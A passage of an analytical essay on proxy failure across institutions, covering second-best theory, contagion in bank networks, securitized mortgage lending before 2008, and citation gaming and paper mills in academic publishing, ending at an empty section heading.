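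Errors can also offset one another. Suppose high schools add ten points to every grade, and a university that knows this raises its cutoff by ten points. It still admits the right students. If half the schools then stop adding points, the university will turn away some of their qualified students, so the partial reform makes its decisions worse.

*The General Theory of Second Best* (Lipsey and Lancaster, 1973, a corrected reprint of their 1956 article) gave this problem its general form. If something prevents a society from meeting one of the conditions for the best outcome, meeting all the others is generally no longer the best policy. *A Note on the Origins of The General Theory of Second Best* (Gradoz, 2025) quotes an example of Lancaster's with three sectors: a competitive one, a monopoly nobody can change, and a monopoly the government regulates. The regulated price should ordinarily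 equal the cost of making one more unit, but with the other monopoly in place it should generally be higher.

A polluting factory gives a numerical example of the effect. Buyers will pay about 100 for the first unit, and the price they will pay falls steadily to zero at 100 units. Each unit costs 20 to make and causes 40 in pollution damage. The factory sets its output by profit, which doesn't include the damage. If it has no competitors, it also restricts output to keep the price up.

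| Situation | Units made | Net benefit to society |
|---|---|---|
| Monopoly, no pollution tax | 40 | 800 |
| Competition, no pollution tax | 80 | 0 |
| Monopoly, pollution taxed at 40 a unit | 20 | 600 |
| Competition, pollution taxed at 40 a unit | 40 | 800 |

Ignoring pollution makes output too high and monopoly makes it too low, and in this example the two errors cancel exactly. Breaking up the monopoly alone would eliminate the whole benefit and taxing pollution alone would eliminate a quarter of it, but doing both at once would do no harm.

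Nothing in the argument is specific to prices. *The General Theory of Second Best Is More General Than You Think* separates the mathematics from its usual economic meaning and extends it to other fields. For proxies, a simple version is enough. If two institutions introduce errors a and b into a decision, and harm grows with the square of the total error, then

harm = (a + b)² = a² + b² + 2ab

The last term is the effect of combining the errors. Two errors of 10 would each do 100 units of harm alone, but together they do 400, so they compound. Errors of 10 and −10 cancel and together do no harm.

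Offsetting errors may partly explain why societies full of poor proxies work as well as they do. This protection isn't very secure, because an exact offset requires luck or constant adjustment and fails as soon as one side changes. But the theory of second best doesn't imply that fixing a single proxy usually backfires. Where errors point the same way, fixing one removes its own harm and the extra harm it causes in combination with the others.

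### Links that absorb small losses and spread large ones

So far, a larger error has done more harm. But some institutions can absorb errors up to a limit and then fail, and *Contagion in Financial Networks* (Gai and Kapadia, 2008) shows that links between them behave differently. The paper simulates 1,000 banks that lend to one another at random. Each bank has capital worth 4 percent of its assets, and loans to other banks make up 20 percent of its assets, split evenly among its borrowers. One bank then fails and repays nothing.

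A bank that lends to four others loses 5 percent of its assets when one of them fails, which is enough to make it fail too. A bank that lends to ten others loses only 2 percent and survives, but if three of the ten fail, it loses 6 percent and fails. Lending to more banks therefore protects a bank from a single failure but exposes it to more of the banks that might fail in a wider crisis.

In the simulation, when banks had an average of three or four borrowers, a single failure brought down more than 5 percent of the system about 80 percent of the time. When the average was above eight, this happened at most five times in 1,000 runs, but every bank failed when it did. Someone who watched such a system survive hundreds of failures would have little idea of the danger. In a later version of the paper, Gai and Kapadia (2010) explain why the financial system's resilience to fairly large shocks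 before 2007 was not a reliable guide to its future strength.

Acemoglu, Ozdaglar and Tahbaz-Salehi (2011), in *Systemic Risk and Stability in Financial Networks*, find a similar reversal as losses grow. Suppose a failing bank owes equal amounts to ten others, each with 4 units of spare capital. If it defaults on 30 units, each loses 3 and all survive. If it defaults on 50, each loses 5 and all ten fail. If the banks were linked only in pairs, the failing bank would take down only its partner, and creditors outside the network would bear the rest of the loss. Acemoglu and colleagues add that this reversal depends on the possibility of default. Where effects pass along links in proportion, as between many industries, the number of links matters much less than how unequal they are.

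This result carries over to metrics only in part. A financial loss gets smaller for each bank as more banks share it, but a rating agency can send the same mistaken rating in full to a thousand investors. In this respect a wrong score is more like an infection, which Gai and Kapadia contrast with their model because extra contacts give it more ways to spread. The protective effect they find in having more connections applies to the number of inputs an institution uses. A university can tolerate an error in one measure if it weighs ten separate ones, but not if it relies on a single grade.

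Gai and Kapadia also assume that banks don't react as the crisis spreads and that a failed bank repays nothing. When they allowed partial repayment, contagion became less likely but the general pattern remained. They cite evidence from real banking systems of fairly little scope for contagion in the United States and Britain, and perhaps more in Germany and the Netherlands.

### When everyone learns from the same imperfect data

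A very small error can also cause a large one if institutions' decisions produce the data they learn from. In Clyde's *Proxy Variables and Feedback Effects in Decision Making* (2023), town leaders decide how much to change police numbers, and they use a national dataset to estimate how police affect crime. The recorded changes in police numbers contain a small random error, but the leaders treat them as exact. The effect they estimate is

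true effect × V/(V + N)

where V is the variance of the real changes across towns and N is the variance of the recording error. If towns change their police numbers a lot, the error hardly matters. If they change them very little, most of the recorded variation is error, and police appear to have no effect on crime. Leaders who believe this have no reason to change police numbers, so V stays low and the data continue to support their belief. Clyde proves that this outcome can persist however small the recording error is, as long as there is some.

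For example, suppose a well-informed leader would change police numbers by one unit for each unit by which the local cost of crime differs from the average, and suppose the recording error is a tenth of the typical difference in cost. Clyde's equations then allow three stable-looking outcomes, in which leaders respond by 0.99 units, by 0.01 units or not at all. The first response is almost right and the other two are almost completely wrong, although the data are equally good in all three cases.

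However, the bad outcomes are fragile when the error is this small. If towns responded by just 0.02 units, the new data would justify a response of about 0.04, and within a few more rounds the response would be close to 0.99. Clyde also proves that if decision-makers try every option with some regularity, nearly perfect data lead to nearly correct beliefs. The danger is greatest when institutions copy a standard practice so closely that nobody produces evidence about the alternatives.

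### What to measure

For the high school, the university and the employer, researchers could answer several of these questions by giving an independent exam to a random sample of students at each stage. They could then measure how much information each handoff loses, compare the errors that different schools make, and estimate c. Checking whether the schools' own grades agree would not be enough, because the grades could share the same error.

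To judge whether a failure could spread, researchers need different information: how many inputs each institution uses, how much weight it gives them, and how large an error it can absorb. Averages can mislead, because *Resilience to Contagion in Financial Networks* (2011) finds that networks with the same average number of links can differ greatly in resilience. The paper proposes an indicator with a threshold beyond which a few initial failures can set off a large cascade. To rule out the trap in Clyde's model, researchers would need to know whether institutions' practices differ by much more than the error in the records.

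Whether two errors reinforce or offset each other is the hardest thing to measure. It takes four comparable cases: one with neither reform, two with one reform each, and one with both. A government that tested the factory reforms separately would see a loss of 800 from breaking up the monopoly and 200 from taxing pollution. It would probably expect a loss of 1,000 from doing both, but there would be no loss.

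## Mortgage lending before 2008 as a chain of proxies

Before the 2008 financial crisis, an American home loan could pass through half a dozen organizations within a year, and most of them judged it by numbers that someone else had produced. Keys, Mukherjee and colleagues report in *Did Securitization Lead to Lax Screening?* (2007) that subprime lending (costlier loans to riskier borrowers) grew from $65 billion in 1995 to $500 billion in 2005. The share of subprime lending that was securitized, or turned into securities and sold to investors, rose from less than 30 percent in 1995 to more than 80 percent in 2006.

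### One loan, eight proxies

Suppose a self-employed roofer wants to borrow $200,000 for a house in 2005. A broker finds him a lender and earns a fee when the loan closes, whether or not he repays it. The lender plans to sell the loan within weeks, so it looks mainly at what the loan's buyer will check, above all his FICO score. The score, usually between 500 and 800, estimates how likely he is to miss a payment in the next two years, based on his past borrowing. It doesn't include his income or savings. His score is 621, one point above the cutoff that most subprime lenders use, and the lender doesn't ask him to prove what he earns.

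An investment bank buys his loan along with thousands of others and sells claims on the whole pool. These claims, called tranches, are ranked. When borrowers default, the lowest tranche takes the first losses, and the top one loses money only after those below it are wiped out. A rating agency estimates the losses with a statistical model and rates the top tranche AAA, its highest grade. The lower tranches are harder to sell, so another firm pools them with similar tranches from elsewhere and divides the new pool the same way. Much of the resulting collateralized debt obligation, or CDO, is also rated AAA.

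| Who relies on the proxy | Goal | Proxy | What the next party tends to stop checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broker | A loan that suits the borrower | Number of loans closed | Whether the application is accurate |
| Lender | Loans that people repay | Number of loans sold | Whether the borrower's income is real and steady |
| Loan buyer | Borrowers who can pay for decades | A score of 620 or more | Anything the score leaves out |
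| Rating agency | A sound estimate of losses | Output of a default model | Whether lenders still screen as they did when the model's data came in |
| Seller of the security | An investment as safe as it looks | AAA rating | The loans in the pool |
| Bank regulator | Enough capital to survive losses | Capital required for that rating | What a fall in house prices would do |
| Pension fund's trustees | Safe savings | A minimum rating in the fund's rules | Whether the fund manager understands the security |
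| Bank's trading partner | Payment even if the bank fails | A rating or price that triggers a demand for collateral | Whether the loans will eventually repay |

The capital rule gave banks their own reason to want AAA ratings. Capital is the money a bank's owners stand to lose before its creditors do. Under US rules in the years before the crisis, a bank typically needed $4 of capital for every $100 of home mortgages it kept, but only $1.60 for every $100 of AAA mortgage securities. The same capital could therefore support two and a half times as much in AAA securities as in mortgages.

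Collateral triggers made the last link in the chain the tightest. The insurer AIG had sold protection on mortgage securities under contracts that required it to hand over cash if the securities lost value or if rating agencies downgraded AIG. The agencies downgraded it on September 15, 2008, and its trading partners demanded billions of dollars. The next day the Federal Reserve agreed to lend AIG up to $85 billion. In Perrow's terms, these contracts removed the slack, because nobody had to decide whether the demand made sense.

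### What one point on a credit score changed

Keys and colleagues (2010) tested whether lenders checked borrowers less carefully when they expected to sell the loan. Using more than a million securitized loans from 2001 to 2006, they compared borrowers with credit scores just above 620 to those just below. The two groups should be nearly identical. But Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the government-sponsored companies that buy many American mortgages, had told lenders since the mid-1990s to be cautious below 620. Keys and colleagues argue that private investors adopted the same cutoff, which made loans just above it easier to sell.

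Among securitized loans with little documentation of income, about twice as many lay just above the line as just below it. The borrowers just above the line should have been very slightly safer, but they defaulted more often. Their default rate was higher by roughly half a percentage point to one point, which is 10 to 25 percent of the average rate of about 5 percent. Interest rates and down payments barely changed at the line.

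Keys and colleagues conclude that lenders had neglected "soft" information, which a loan officer can learn but can't easily prove to a buyer of the loan, such as whether the roofer is likely to keep getting work. Loans with full documentation support this reading. The number of these loans also doubled at their cutoff, a credit score of 600, but their default rate did not change significantly.

Bubb and Kaufman, in *Securitization and Moral Hazard*, accept the jump in defaults but dispute its cause. The original study's main data contained only loans that lenders had sold, so it could not show whether a loan just above 620 was more likely to be sold than one just below. Bubb and Kaufman used records that also included loans lenders had kept, and found that the number of loans and the default rate jumped at 620 but the share of loans sold did not.

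They think lenders adopted the cutoff because Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac required it and popular underwriting software applied it. A thorough check costs about the same for every applicant, so it can make sense to check only those below a certain score. On this account, lenders accept a few extra defaults just above the line in exchange for spending less on checks, and those defaults need not indicate proxy failure.

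Keys and colleagues had tried to rule this out by looking at Georgia and New Jersey, where laws against predatory lending briefly made loans hard to securitize. The difference in defaults at 620 shrank while lenders were subject to those laws. Bubb and Kaufman answer that the laws also aimed to reduce defaults directly and did not change the share of loans sold. *Lender Screening and the Role of Securitization* (Keys, Seru and Vig, 2012) used data on both sold and retained loans, and again found that securitization affected how lenders screened poorly documented subprime loans, both through the share sold and through how quickly lenders could sell them.

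In *Further Investigations into the Origin of Credit Score Cutoff Rules* (2011), Bubb and Kaufman point to an estimate from one lender in which the share of loans sold rose by 1.7 points at the cutoff while the default rate rose by 10. Such a small increase in sales is unlikely to have caused such a large increase in defaults. They also found that lenders kept using the cutoff in 2008 and 2009, after the private market for mortgage securities had collapsed.

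That persistence makes Bubb and Kaufman's explanation of the 620 cutoff the stronger one. Both sides agree that a number took the place of a check, since lenders looked less closely at an applicant with a score of 621 than at one with 619. But if large buyers imposed the rule, the cutoff is evidence that a buyer can control how a seller works, which is a reason to worry less about handoffs. Selling loans may still have weakened screening on both sides of the cutoff, which comparing 619 with 621 would not detect.

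### Models that learned from an earlier market

Changes in lending over time provide a test that doesn't rely on the cutoff. Rajan, Seru and Vig (2015), in *The failure of models that predict failure*, argue that as lenders sold more of their loans, they began to set interest rates using only the information they reported to investors. In their 2009 draft, a borrower's credit score and the size of the loan relative to the house's value together explained 3 percent of the variation in subprime interest rates in 1997 and almost 50 percent by 2006.

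They then fitted a default model, similar to those the rating agencies used, to loans made between 1997 and 2000, when lenders sold a smaller share of their loans. The model predicted that about 6 percent of loans made in 2004 would default within two years, but 13.9 percent did. The errors were largest for borrowers with low credit scores and small down payments, for whom a loan officer's private judgment would have been most useful. A similar model fitted only to late-1990s loans with little documentation predicted the next year's defaults fairly accurately.

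This resembles the causal mechanism in Manheim and Garrabrant's list, in which an intervention breaks the link between proxy and goal. Lenders once also interviewed borrowers who had a score of 621, but later nobody did, though the score itself could be as accurate as before.

A nationwide fall in house prices cannot explain the model's error for 2004 loans, because national prices were still higher two years later than when lenders made those loans. Falling prices do explain much of the error for later loans. When Rajan and colleagues refitted the model each year and added changes in state house prices, about half of the error remained. That half is closer to an upper limit on the effect of lost screening than an estimate of it, because it also includes the effects of anything else the model omits.

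Some of the reported numbers were false. Piskorski, Seru and Witkin (2015), in *Asset Quality Misrepresentation by Financial Intermediaries*, found wrong information about the borrower's stake in the house in 7 to 14 percent of loans. According to an earlier version of the study, they compared what sellers had told investors with credit-bureau records, which showed whether the borrower lived in the house and whether a second loan was secured on it. Every reputable firm in the sample had sold securities with such errors, and the misstatements probably entered late in the chain. The investor could therefore have received a false description of the loan even if the roofer and his broker were honest.

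The misreported loans defaulted at a rate 70 percent higher than similar loans, but the effect across the whole market is modest. If one loan in ten defaults 1.7 times as often as the rest, total defaults are 7 percent higher than if every loan performed like the accurately reported ones. Some of those extra defaults would have happened even with accurate reporting, since a second loan strains a borrower's budget either way. The Atlanta Fed's *Asset-Quality Misrepresentation as a Factor in the Financial Crisis* (2013), a response to the first version of the study, goes further and argues that the deception had little or no effect on what investors decided to buy.

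### How re-pooling magnified a small error

The rating agencies did not always follow their own models. *Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?* (Griffin and Tang, 2012) compared the AAA tranches of 916 CDOs with the sizes that a leading agency's main model supported. According to an earlier draft of the paper, the actual tranches were on average 12.1 percent larger. The CDOs that did worst in the model got the largest upward adjustments to their AAA tranches, and those with larger adjustments later suffered worse downgrades. *Rating Shopping or Catering?* connects such adjustments with competition among the agencies.

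Even an extra 12 percent, which looks like mild optimization, can matter more once a pool is divided into tranches. Coval, Jurek and Stafford showed in 2009 that this division amplifies any mistake about the underlying loans. Marginal Revolution's *The Dark Magic of Structured Finance* (2010) gives an example based on their work, in which 100 mortgages each have an independent 5 percent chance of defaulting. The tenth tranche pays in full if nine or fewer default and pays nothing otherwise, so it fails 2.82 percent of the time.

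A bank could then pool 100 of these tenth tranches, each from a separate set of mortgages, divide the pool by the same rule, and repeat the process with the new tranches. The table compares the results if the true default rate is 5 percent, as everyone believed, and if it is 6 percent.

| Security | Chance of failure if mortgages default at 5% | Chance of failure if mortgages default at 6% |
|---|---|---|
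| One mortgage | 5% | 6% |
| Tenth tranche of the mortgages | 2.8% | 7.8% |
| Tenth tranche after pooling those tranches | 0.05% | 25% |
| Tenth tranche after pooling once more | Practically zero | Over 99.9% |

If the default rate is one percentage point higher than people thought, a single mortgage is 1.2 times as risky as they estimated, the tenth tranche is nearly three times as risky, and the security made by one more round of pooling is about 450 times as risky. The error grows because of the threshold of ten failures. Each new pool makes its tenth tranche safer while the expected number of failures stays well below ten, but this protection quickly disappears as that number approaches ten. An analyst who looked only at the mortgages would not have been alarmed by a default rate of 6 percent.

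The example also assumes that mortgages fail independently. Suppose the default rate does average 5 percent, but is 3 percent in nine years out of ten and 23 percent in the tenth, when house prices fall everywhere. The tranche made from tranches then fails about 10 percent of the time instead of 0.05 percent, even though the estimate of the average default rate was correct. Pooling loans from many cities averages out local bad luck but not the risks that all the loans share.

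Re-pooling also helped the market grow. According to *Lemons and CDOs* (2012), CDOs were a major reason firms issued so many more loan-backed securities between 2004 and 2007, because a CDO could turn lower-rated securities into collateral for new AAA ones.

The ratings of CDOs then collapsed. Benmelech's *The Credit Rating Crisis* reports more than 2,000 downgrades of structured securities, a group that includes CDOs, in November 2007 alone. In 500 cases, agencies cut the rating by more than ten notches, enough to take a security from AAA to junk.

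### Small losses on most AAA mortgage securities

Ordinary mortgage securities, those backed directly by the loans, did much better than their reputation suggests. Ospina and Uhlig (2018), in *Mortgage-Backed Securities and the Financial Crisis of 2008*, found that AAA securities without backing from Fannie Mae, Freddie Mac or Ginnie Mae had lost 2.3 percent on average by 2013. A small share of all the securities accounted for most of the losses, and Ospina and Uhlig judge that the AAA ones were modestly misrated.

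A passage quoted in *The AAA tranche of subprime science, revisited* (2018) puts the loss on AAA subprime securities at 0.42 percent, compared with 2.2 percent on AAA securities backed by prime loans, which went to safer borrowers. The tranches below the AAA subprime securities had absorbed most of the losses, as their designers intended. NBER's *Evaluating the Role of Credit Ratings in the 2008 Crisis* gives total losses across all ratings of less than $350 billion, about 6.5 percent of the market's value before the crisis.

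These figures seriously undermine any account in which institutions sold each other worthless securities under false ratings. They don't completely vindicate the ratings, though. Investors buy AAA securities because they expect almost no loss, so even 0.42 percent is a lot. The study also covers only mortgage securities, not the CDOs that other firms built from the weaker ones.

Market prices at the time implied much larger losses. Rajan and colleagues note that an index tied to AAA subprime securities fell by about 45 percent in the eight months from July 2007. The index and the loss figures cover different securities, but that explains only part of the gap. Many holders must have sold, or marked down, securities that later repaid almost in full.

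Foote, Gerardi and Willen (2012), in *Why Did So Many People Make So Many Ex Post Bad Decisions?*, argue that borrowers and investors acted reasonably given their beliefs about house prices, which were far too optimistic. They reject the story that insiders deceived everyone else. The Money Illusion's *Mistakes were made* lists some of their evidence, including that the mortgage market saw little innovation in the 2000s. Bubb and Kaufman likewise observe that lenders securitized 65 percent of all new mortgages in 1993 and 68 percent in 2006. The chain had worked for years without a disaster, although its subprime part was much newer.

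The distribution of losses also fits their account. The published version of Benmelech's paper, *Credit Rating Crisis* (2009), tallies about $520 billion of write-downs, of which banks bore about $404 billion. If bankers had known the securities were bad, it is odd that their own firms held so many. (The people who packaged the loans were not always the ones who would lose their jobs over them.)

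But a chain of proxies does not require deceit. A shared belief in rising prices helps explain why people at each link stopped checking. If the roofer's house will be worth more next year, he can sell it or take out a new loan if he can't pay, so the lender gets its money back and his income hardly matters. Rising prices also kept defaults low, which made the models, the ratings and the indicators that supervisors followed look reliable.

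### A cascade, a shared error or a run?

No study divides the damage among weak proxies, the mistake about prices, and the borrowing that left banks so exposed. Any division is a judgment that depends on which damage one means.

House prices mattered most for defaults. Lost screening explains at most about half of the defaults that Rajan and colleagues' model failed to predict, and probably much less. False reporting added perhaps 5 to 10 percent to total defaults. Even if lenders' plans to sell loans caused the entire jump at 620, they added only one percentage point of defaults in one part of the market.

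The handoffs and the fall in prices also made each other's effects worse. If prices rise by a tenth, a roofer who exaggerated his income can sell the house and repay the loan. If they fall by a fifth, he can't, while a neighbor with a steady wage probably keeps paying. Careless screening therefore does little harm when prices rise but a lot when they fall, so some of the defaults resulted from both causes together.

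The cascade explains more of the damage from the CDOs. A mistake about house prices would have hurt investors who held mortgages directly, but only in proportion to the mistake. Re-pooling turned it into the near-total failure of securities that banks and funds had bought because of a rating. Each agency's 12 percent and each lender's skipped phone call were too small to bring down a bank alone. They were dangerous because they all depended on the same assumption about prices, and because later buyers accepted the result as a fact about safety.

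Leverage (the use of borrowed money) and runs by frightened lenders explain why this became a financial crisis. US shares lost several trillion dollars in value after 2000 without threatening the banks, because most shareholders had not borrowed to buy them. By contrast, a bank holding $100 of AAA mortgage securities might fund them with $1.60 of its own capital and $98.40 borrowed overnight. It survives if the securities lose 0.42 percent but fails if they lose 2.3 percent, the AAA average. If its lenders panic and it has to sell at a 10 percent discount, it loses about six times its capital, even if the securities would eventually have paid almost in full.

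The bank's capital was thin partly because the amount required depended on a proxy, the rating. If the rule had required the same $4 for AAA securities as for ordinary mortgages, the bank could have absorbed the average AAA loss even with no improvement in the ratings, but it would still have failed in the forced sale.

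## Research metrics that feed one another

Metrics in academic research form a loop, whereas a mortgage passed down a chain of organizations and the borrower eventually either repaid it or didn't. Citations raise the standing of the journals that published the cited papers, and hiring committees and grant panels use that standing to judge researchers. University rankings count papers and citations, and a high rank attracts students and money, which pay for more research and papers.

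| Party | Goal | Proxy it watches | How it passes the pressure on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher | True and useful findings | Papers and citations | Submits to journals with high impact factors |
| Journal | Sound articles | Impact factor | Prefers papers that others will cite soon |
| Hiring committee or funder | Able researchers | Number of papers, and the journals they appeared in | Rewards people who publish often in those journals |
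| University | Good research and teaching | Place in the rankings | Recruits people who raise it |
| Student or donor | A good education, or a gift well spent | The university's rank | Brings the money that pays for more papers |

### What a hundred citations can do

A journal's impact factor is the average number of citations its recent articles receive in a year. For 2025 it is

citations in 2025 to items from 2023 and 2024 ÷ articles published in 2023 and 2024

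Suppose a journal publishes 100 articles a year, and in 2025 the 200 articles from the previous two years receive 400 citations. Its impact factor is 2.0. If the editor persuades contributors to add five references to those articles in each of 20 new papers, the journal gains 100 citations and its impact factor rises to 2.5. Five extra references in a list of forty would hardly look odd. In a journal twenty times as large, the same 100 citations would raise the impact factor only to 2.025, so a small journal's impact factor is much easier to inflate.

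The editor can also raise the impact factor by reducing the number of articles in the denominator. Editorials and commentaries usually don't count as articles, but citations to them still count. If the journal had labeled 20 of its 200 articles as commentaries, the same 400 citations would have given it an impact factor of 2.22 instead of 2.

### When everyone at the table gains

Watve's *Proxy failure in academia* (2024), a commentary on the paper by John and colleagues, describes why such habits are hard to stop. In what he calls proxy complementarity, several kinds of people or organizations benefit from a proxy in different ways, and each makes the others more dependent on it.

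Suppose a reviewer will approve a paper only if its author cites three of the reviewer's articles. The author gets a publication and the reviewer gets three citations. If the reviewer's articles are recent and appeared in the same journal, the journal's impact factor rises too. A funder that later counts the author's publications saves the time it would have spent reading them. The deal harms readers who follow useless references and researchers who refuse such deals, and neither group has a say in it.

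In a loop, an error can return to the institution that made it, whereas in a one-way chain it reaches each later institution only once. Suppose a higher impact factor attracts better-known authors, whose papers bring the journal more citations, and each gain is half the size of the one before. A first gain of 100 citations would lead to another 50, then 25, and so on, approaching a total of 200. If each gain were nine-tenths of the one before, the total would approach 1,000. Watve explains how the loop could magnify small distortions, but he doesn't estimate this fraction, which determines how much they grow.

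Watve argues that a company's owners can compare a department's targets with profit and drop the ones that don't help, but universities and funders have no independent way to judge scientific progress. They may come to treat publications as progress itself. He calls such a measure a predatory proxy because it replaces the goal. Publishers can earn large profits from a journal's prestige while contributing little to the science.

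Many researchers game metrics reluctantly. Fire and Guestrin (2019), in *Over-optimization of academic publishing metrics*, cite surveys by Fong and Wilhite that drew more than 12,000 responses from scholars in 18 disciplines. Most respondents disapproved of manipulating citations and authorship, but many felt pressure to do it. About nine in ten recipients didn't answer, so we can't infer from the surveys how common the practice is.

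### Italy changes the rules

A 2010 Italian law offers better evidence, because it changed researchers' incentives at a known time. It required anyone who wanted to become an associate or full professor to qualify nationally first. In the sciences, the rules set thresholds for number of articles, number of citations and h-index, and candidates generally had to pass two of the three. The h-index is the largest number h for which a researcher has h papers with at least h citations each. The thresholds were initially the medians for professors who already held the rank, and self-citations counted.

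A few citations can raise a candidate's h-index. Suppose she has nine papers with at least ten citations each and a tenth with eight, so her h-index is 9. If she cites the tenth paper in her next two articles, her h-index rises to 10.

Baccini, De Nicolao and Petrovich (2019), in *Citation gaming induced by bibliometric evaluation*, looked for the effect across all of Italy. They measured "inwardness", the share of citations to a country's papers that come from papers with at least one author in the same country. This captures both authors who cite themselves and citation clubs, whose members cite one another. They compared Italy with the ten other countries in the G10, which has eleven members.

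| Country | Rise in inwardness, 2000–2008 (percentage points) | Rise in inwardness, 2008–2016 (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Italy | 1.8 | 8.3 |
| Germany | 1.7 | 5.5 |
| United Kingdom | 1.5 | 4.4 |
| France | 1.6 | 2.7 |
| Average of all eleven | 1.2 | 4.0 |

Italy's inwardness reached 30.7 percent in 2016. If it had risen after 2008 by the average for the other ten countries, it would have been about 26 percent. About six of every 100 citations to Italian papers would have to be extra citations from within Italy to account for the difference. The effect was mild but widespread, as Italy had the largest increase in 23 of 27 research fields.

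Baccini and colleagues consider two innocent explanations. International collaboration raises inwardness, because a paper by French and Italian authors counts as domestic for both countries. But Italy's international collaboration did not rise unusually. Italian researchers might also have turned to narrower topics that few foreigners study. They have no direct evidence against this, but the shift would have had to happen in most fields at once, only in Italy, and just as the rules changed.

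Inwardness began to accelerate around 2010, slightly before the new rules took effect. This is weaker evidence against the rules as the cause than it seems, because the study dates citations by the year of the cited paper. A researcher who responded to the rules in 2012 by citing her 2010 papers would raise the figure for 2010.

The national figures can't show who changed their behavior, but a study of four research areas by Seeber and others, cited by Baccini and colleagues, found that scientists who needed to qualify increased their self-citations significantly after 2010. Together, these findings make a strong case that the rules changed how Italians cite, but they don't show that Italian research got worse. If candidates within a field had added citations equally, their order would barely have changed, except that any who refused would have ranked lower.

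### More authors, shorter papers

Fire and Guestrin looked for similar pressure over a much longer period, in a database of more than 120 million papers. To study trends in the papers themselves, they mostly used the roughly 22 million with at least five references.

Papers had an average of 1.4 authors in 1900 and 4.5 in 2014. Their average length fell from 14.4 pages in 1950 to 8.4 in 2014, and the share that cited their authors' earlier work rose from 3.7 to 8.3 percent. Researchers who began publishing in 2000 produced about 4 papers in their first ten years, compared with about 1.6 for those who began in 1950.

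These trends fit the theory that researchers are chasing counts, but they have other explanations. Unlike Baccini's study, which had ten other countries for comparison, this one has no comparison group that didn't face the same incentives. Larger experiments may explain the longer author lists. One of the study's examples is a paper with more than 1,000 authors from LIGO, the observatory that first detected gravitational waves.

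Adding authors to papers can also raise everyone's publication count without any extra work. Four researchers who each write one paper alone would have four publications each, instead of one, if they put all their names on every paper. Fire and Guestrin cite a study by Fanelli and Larivière of more than 40,000 researchers, which found that publication rates have mostly fallen after adjusting for co-authorship. Much of the apparent rise in productivity may therefore come from counting the same paper once for each author, which misleads hiring committees but doesn't make the published papers worse.

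### A market in papers

Some researchers buy a paper instead of doing the research. Paper mills mass-produce poor or fabricated articles and sell places in their author lists. In 2025 Reese Richardson and colleagues traced this trade in *The entities enabling scientific fraud at scale are large, resilient, and growing*, along with the brokers who place the articles and the journals that accept them without checking.

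At the journal *PLOS One*, 45 editors handled 1.3 percent of the articles but 30.2 percent of those retracted, according to Retraction Watch's *Fighting coordinated publication fraud is like ‘emptying an overflowing bathtub’* (2025). Articles they handled were therefore about 33 times as likely to be retracted as those handled by other editors. Investigators may have looked harder at papers connected to known cases, but that is unlikely to explain such a large gap. The publisher replied that it has since tightened its screening and that the problem affects the whole industry.

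The study also followed an Indian broker that guaranteed publication in the journals it advertised. Scopus, a large research database, dropped a third of those journals, compared with 0.5 percent of others. The broker then added new ones to its list. *A do-or-die moment for the scientific enterprise* (Richardson, 2025) adds that five of the broker's journals had published more than 20,000 articles, most of them well outside the subjects the journals claimed to cover.

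Mild choices can create demand for fabricated papers, even though buying one is not mild optimization. For example, a hospital creates this demand when it picks between two similar doctors by counting their publications. As *Machine learning based screening of potential paper mill publications in cancer research* notes, the paper mills that sell fabricated papers also often cite their own products, which can directly raise the scores of their customers and of the journals that accept the papers.

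The number of suspected mill papers doubles every 1.5 years. The table shows the growth over six years if the study's rates continued.

| Papers per year | Doubling time | Growth over six years |
|---|---|---|
| All papers | 15 years | 1.3 times |
| Retracted papers | 3 to 4 years | About 3 times |
| Suspected mill papers | 1.5 years | 16 times |

Richardson's group combined lists that experts had compiled, so some of the growth may come from better detection. The lists probably also miss many papers. The group estimates that mills may have produced 100 times as many papers as it identified (New York Times, 2025).

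The cancer study cites another estimate of more than 400,000 suspected papers in twenty years. That would be about 1 percent of all papers if researchers published 1.8 million a year, which is Fire and Guestrin's figure for 2014 papers with at least five references. The suspected papers are unevenly distributed. In RNA biology, Richardson's group found that journals had retracted about 4 percent of papers in the affected subfields and 0.1 percent in others.

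### Cheap text and expensive reading

Language models could make this imbalance worse. Singer (2025), in *Confronting the inevitable*, argues that text-generating AI is pushing the cost of producing another fraudulent paper toward zero while peer review stays expensive. A journal editor writes in *The Challenges of Scientific Publishing* that paper mills once employed people with PhDs to prepare papers but now also use AI, and that models trained on open datasets can invent plausible results. Singer thinks AI can also help detect fraud by checking for implausible links between authors and editors.

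Both articles are opinion pieces, and neither measures how much AI has changed the number or quality of papers. Paper mills grew quickly before chatbots were widely available, probably by filling in templates of ready-made sentences. AI therefore can't have started this growth, though it could remove a limit on it.

Honest researchers who write faster would strain peer review as well. Suppose a field's journals receive 1,000 papers a year, and three reviewers each spend five hours on every paper. If submissions rise by half and reviewers have no more time, each review gets three hours and twenty minutes. Reviewers could use AI to catch up, but Kim and colleagues found that a model tends to overlook mistakes it would have made itself.

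### How much does correction remove?

Journals sometimes retract papers on a large scale. After buying the publisher Hindawi, Wiley retracted nearly 11,000 papers suspected of coming from paper mills and closed 19 journals in two years. Most retractions now come in batches of ten or more from one journal on one day, which Richardson takes as a sign that publishers know the fraud is organized.

Only 28.7 percent of the suspected mill papers in the study's data had been retracted, and Richardson's group expects the eventual share to be about a quarter. If a fake paper is worth one unit to its buyer and has a one-in-four chance of retraction, the penalty must exceed four units for the buyer to lose on average. The buyer may also have a permanent job by the time the paper is retracted.

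*Modelling science trustworthiness under publish or perish pressure* reaches a similar conclusion by simulating diligent, careless and unethical researchers competing for grants. With the values it uses, detection has to be about 77 percent effective before unethical researchers' funding falls to zero. Retraction is not the same as detection, but a retraction rate near 25 percent is far below that level. Removing journals from databases does less, since the main databases each drop fewer than 100 journals a year and one of them ranks more than 22,000.

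Correction is stronger where one organization controls a valuable list. Clarivate, the company that publishes impact factors, names the world's most highly cited researchers each year. The Shanghai ranking bases a fifth of a university's score on how many of these researchers it has, so adding even one can be worth money to a university. Some universities have paid scientists employed elsewhere to name the university as an affiliation.

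Clarivate excluded about 300 candidates (4.5 percent) from its Highly Cited Researchers list in 2021 and about 2,000 (23 percent) in 2024. Retraction Watch's *Math is back as Clarivate boosts integrity markers in Highly Cited Researchers* reports that it excluded 2,400 in 2025, including 432 who had published implausibly many papers. Clarivate also applied its criteria more consistently that year, so the increase doesn't measure the growth of manipulation. CGIAR, a network of agricultural research centers, points out that exclusion is not a finding of misconduct. Still, Clarivate sells these metrics and no longer trusts them to choose its list without human review.

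### Did science still advance?

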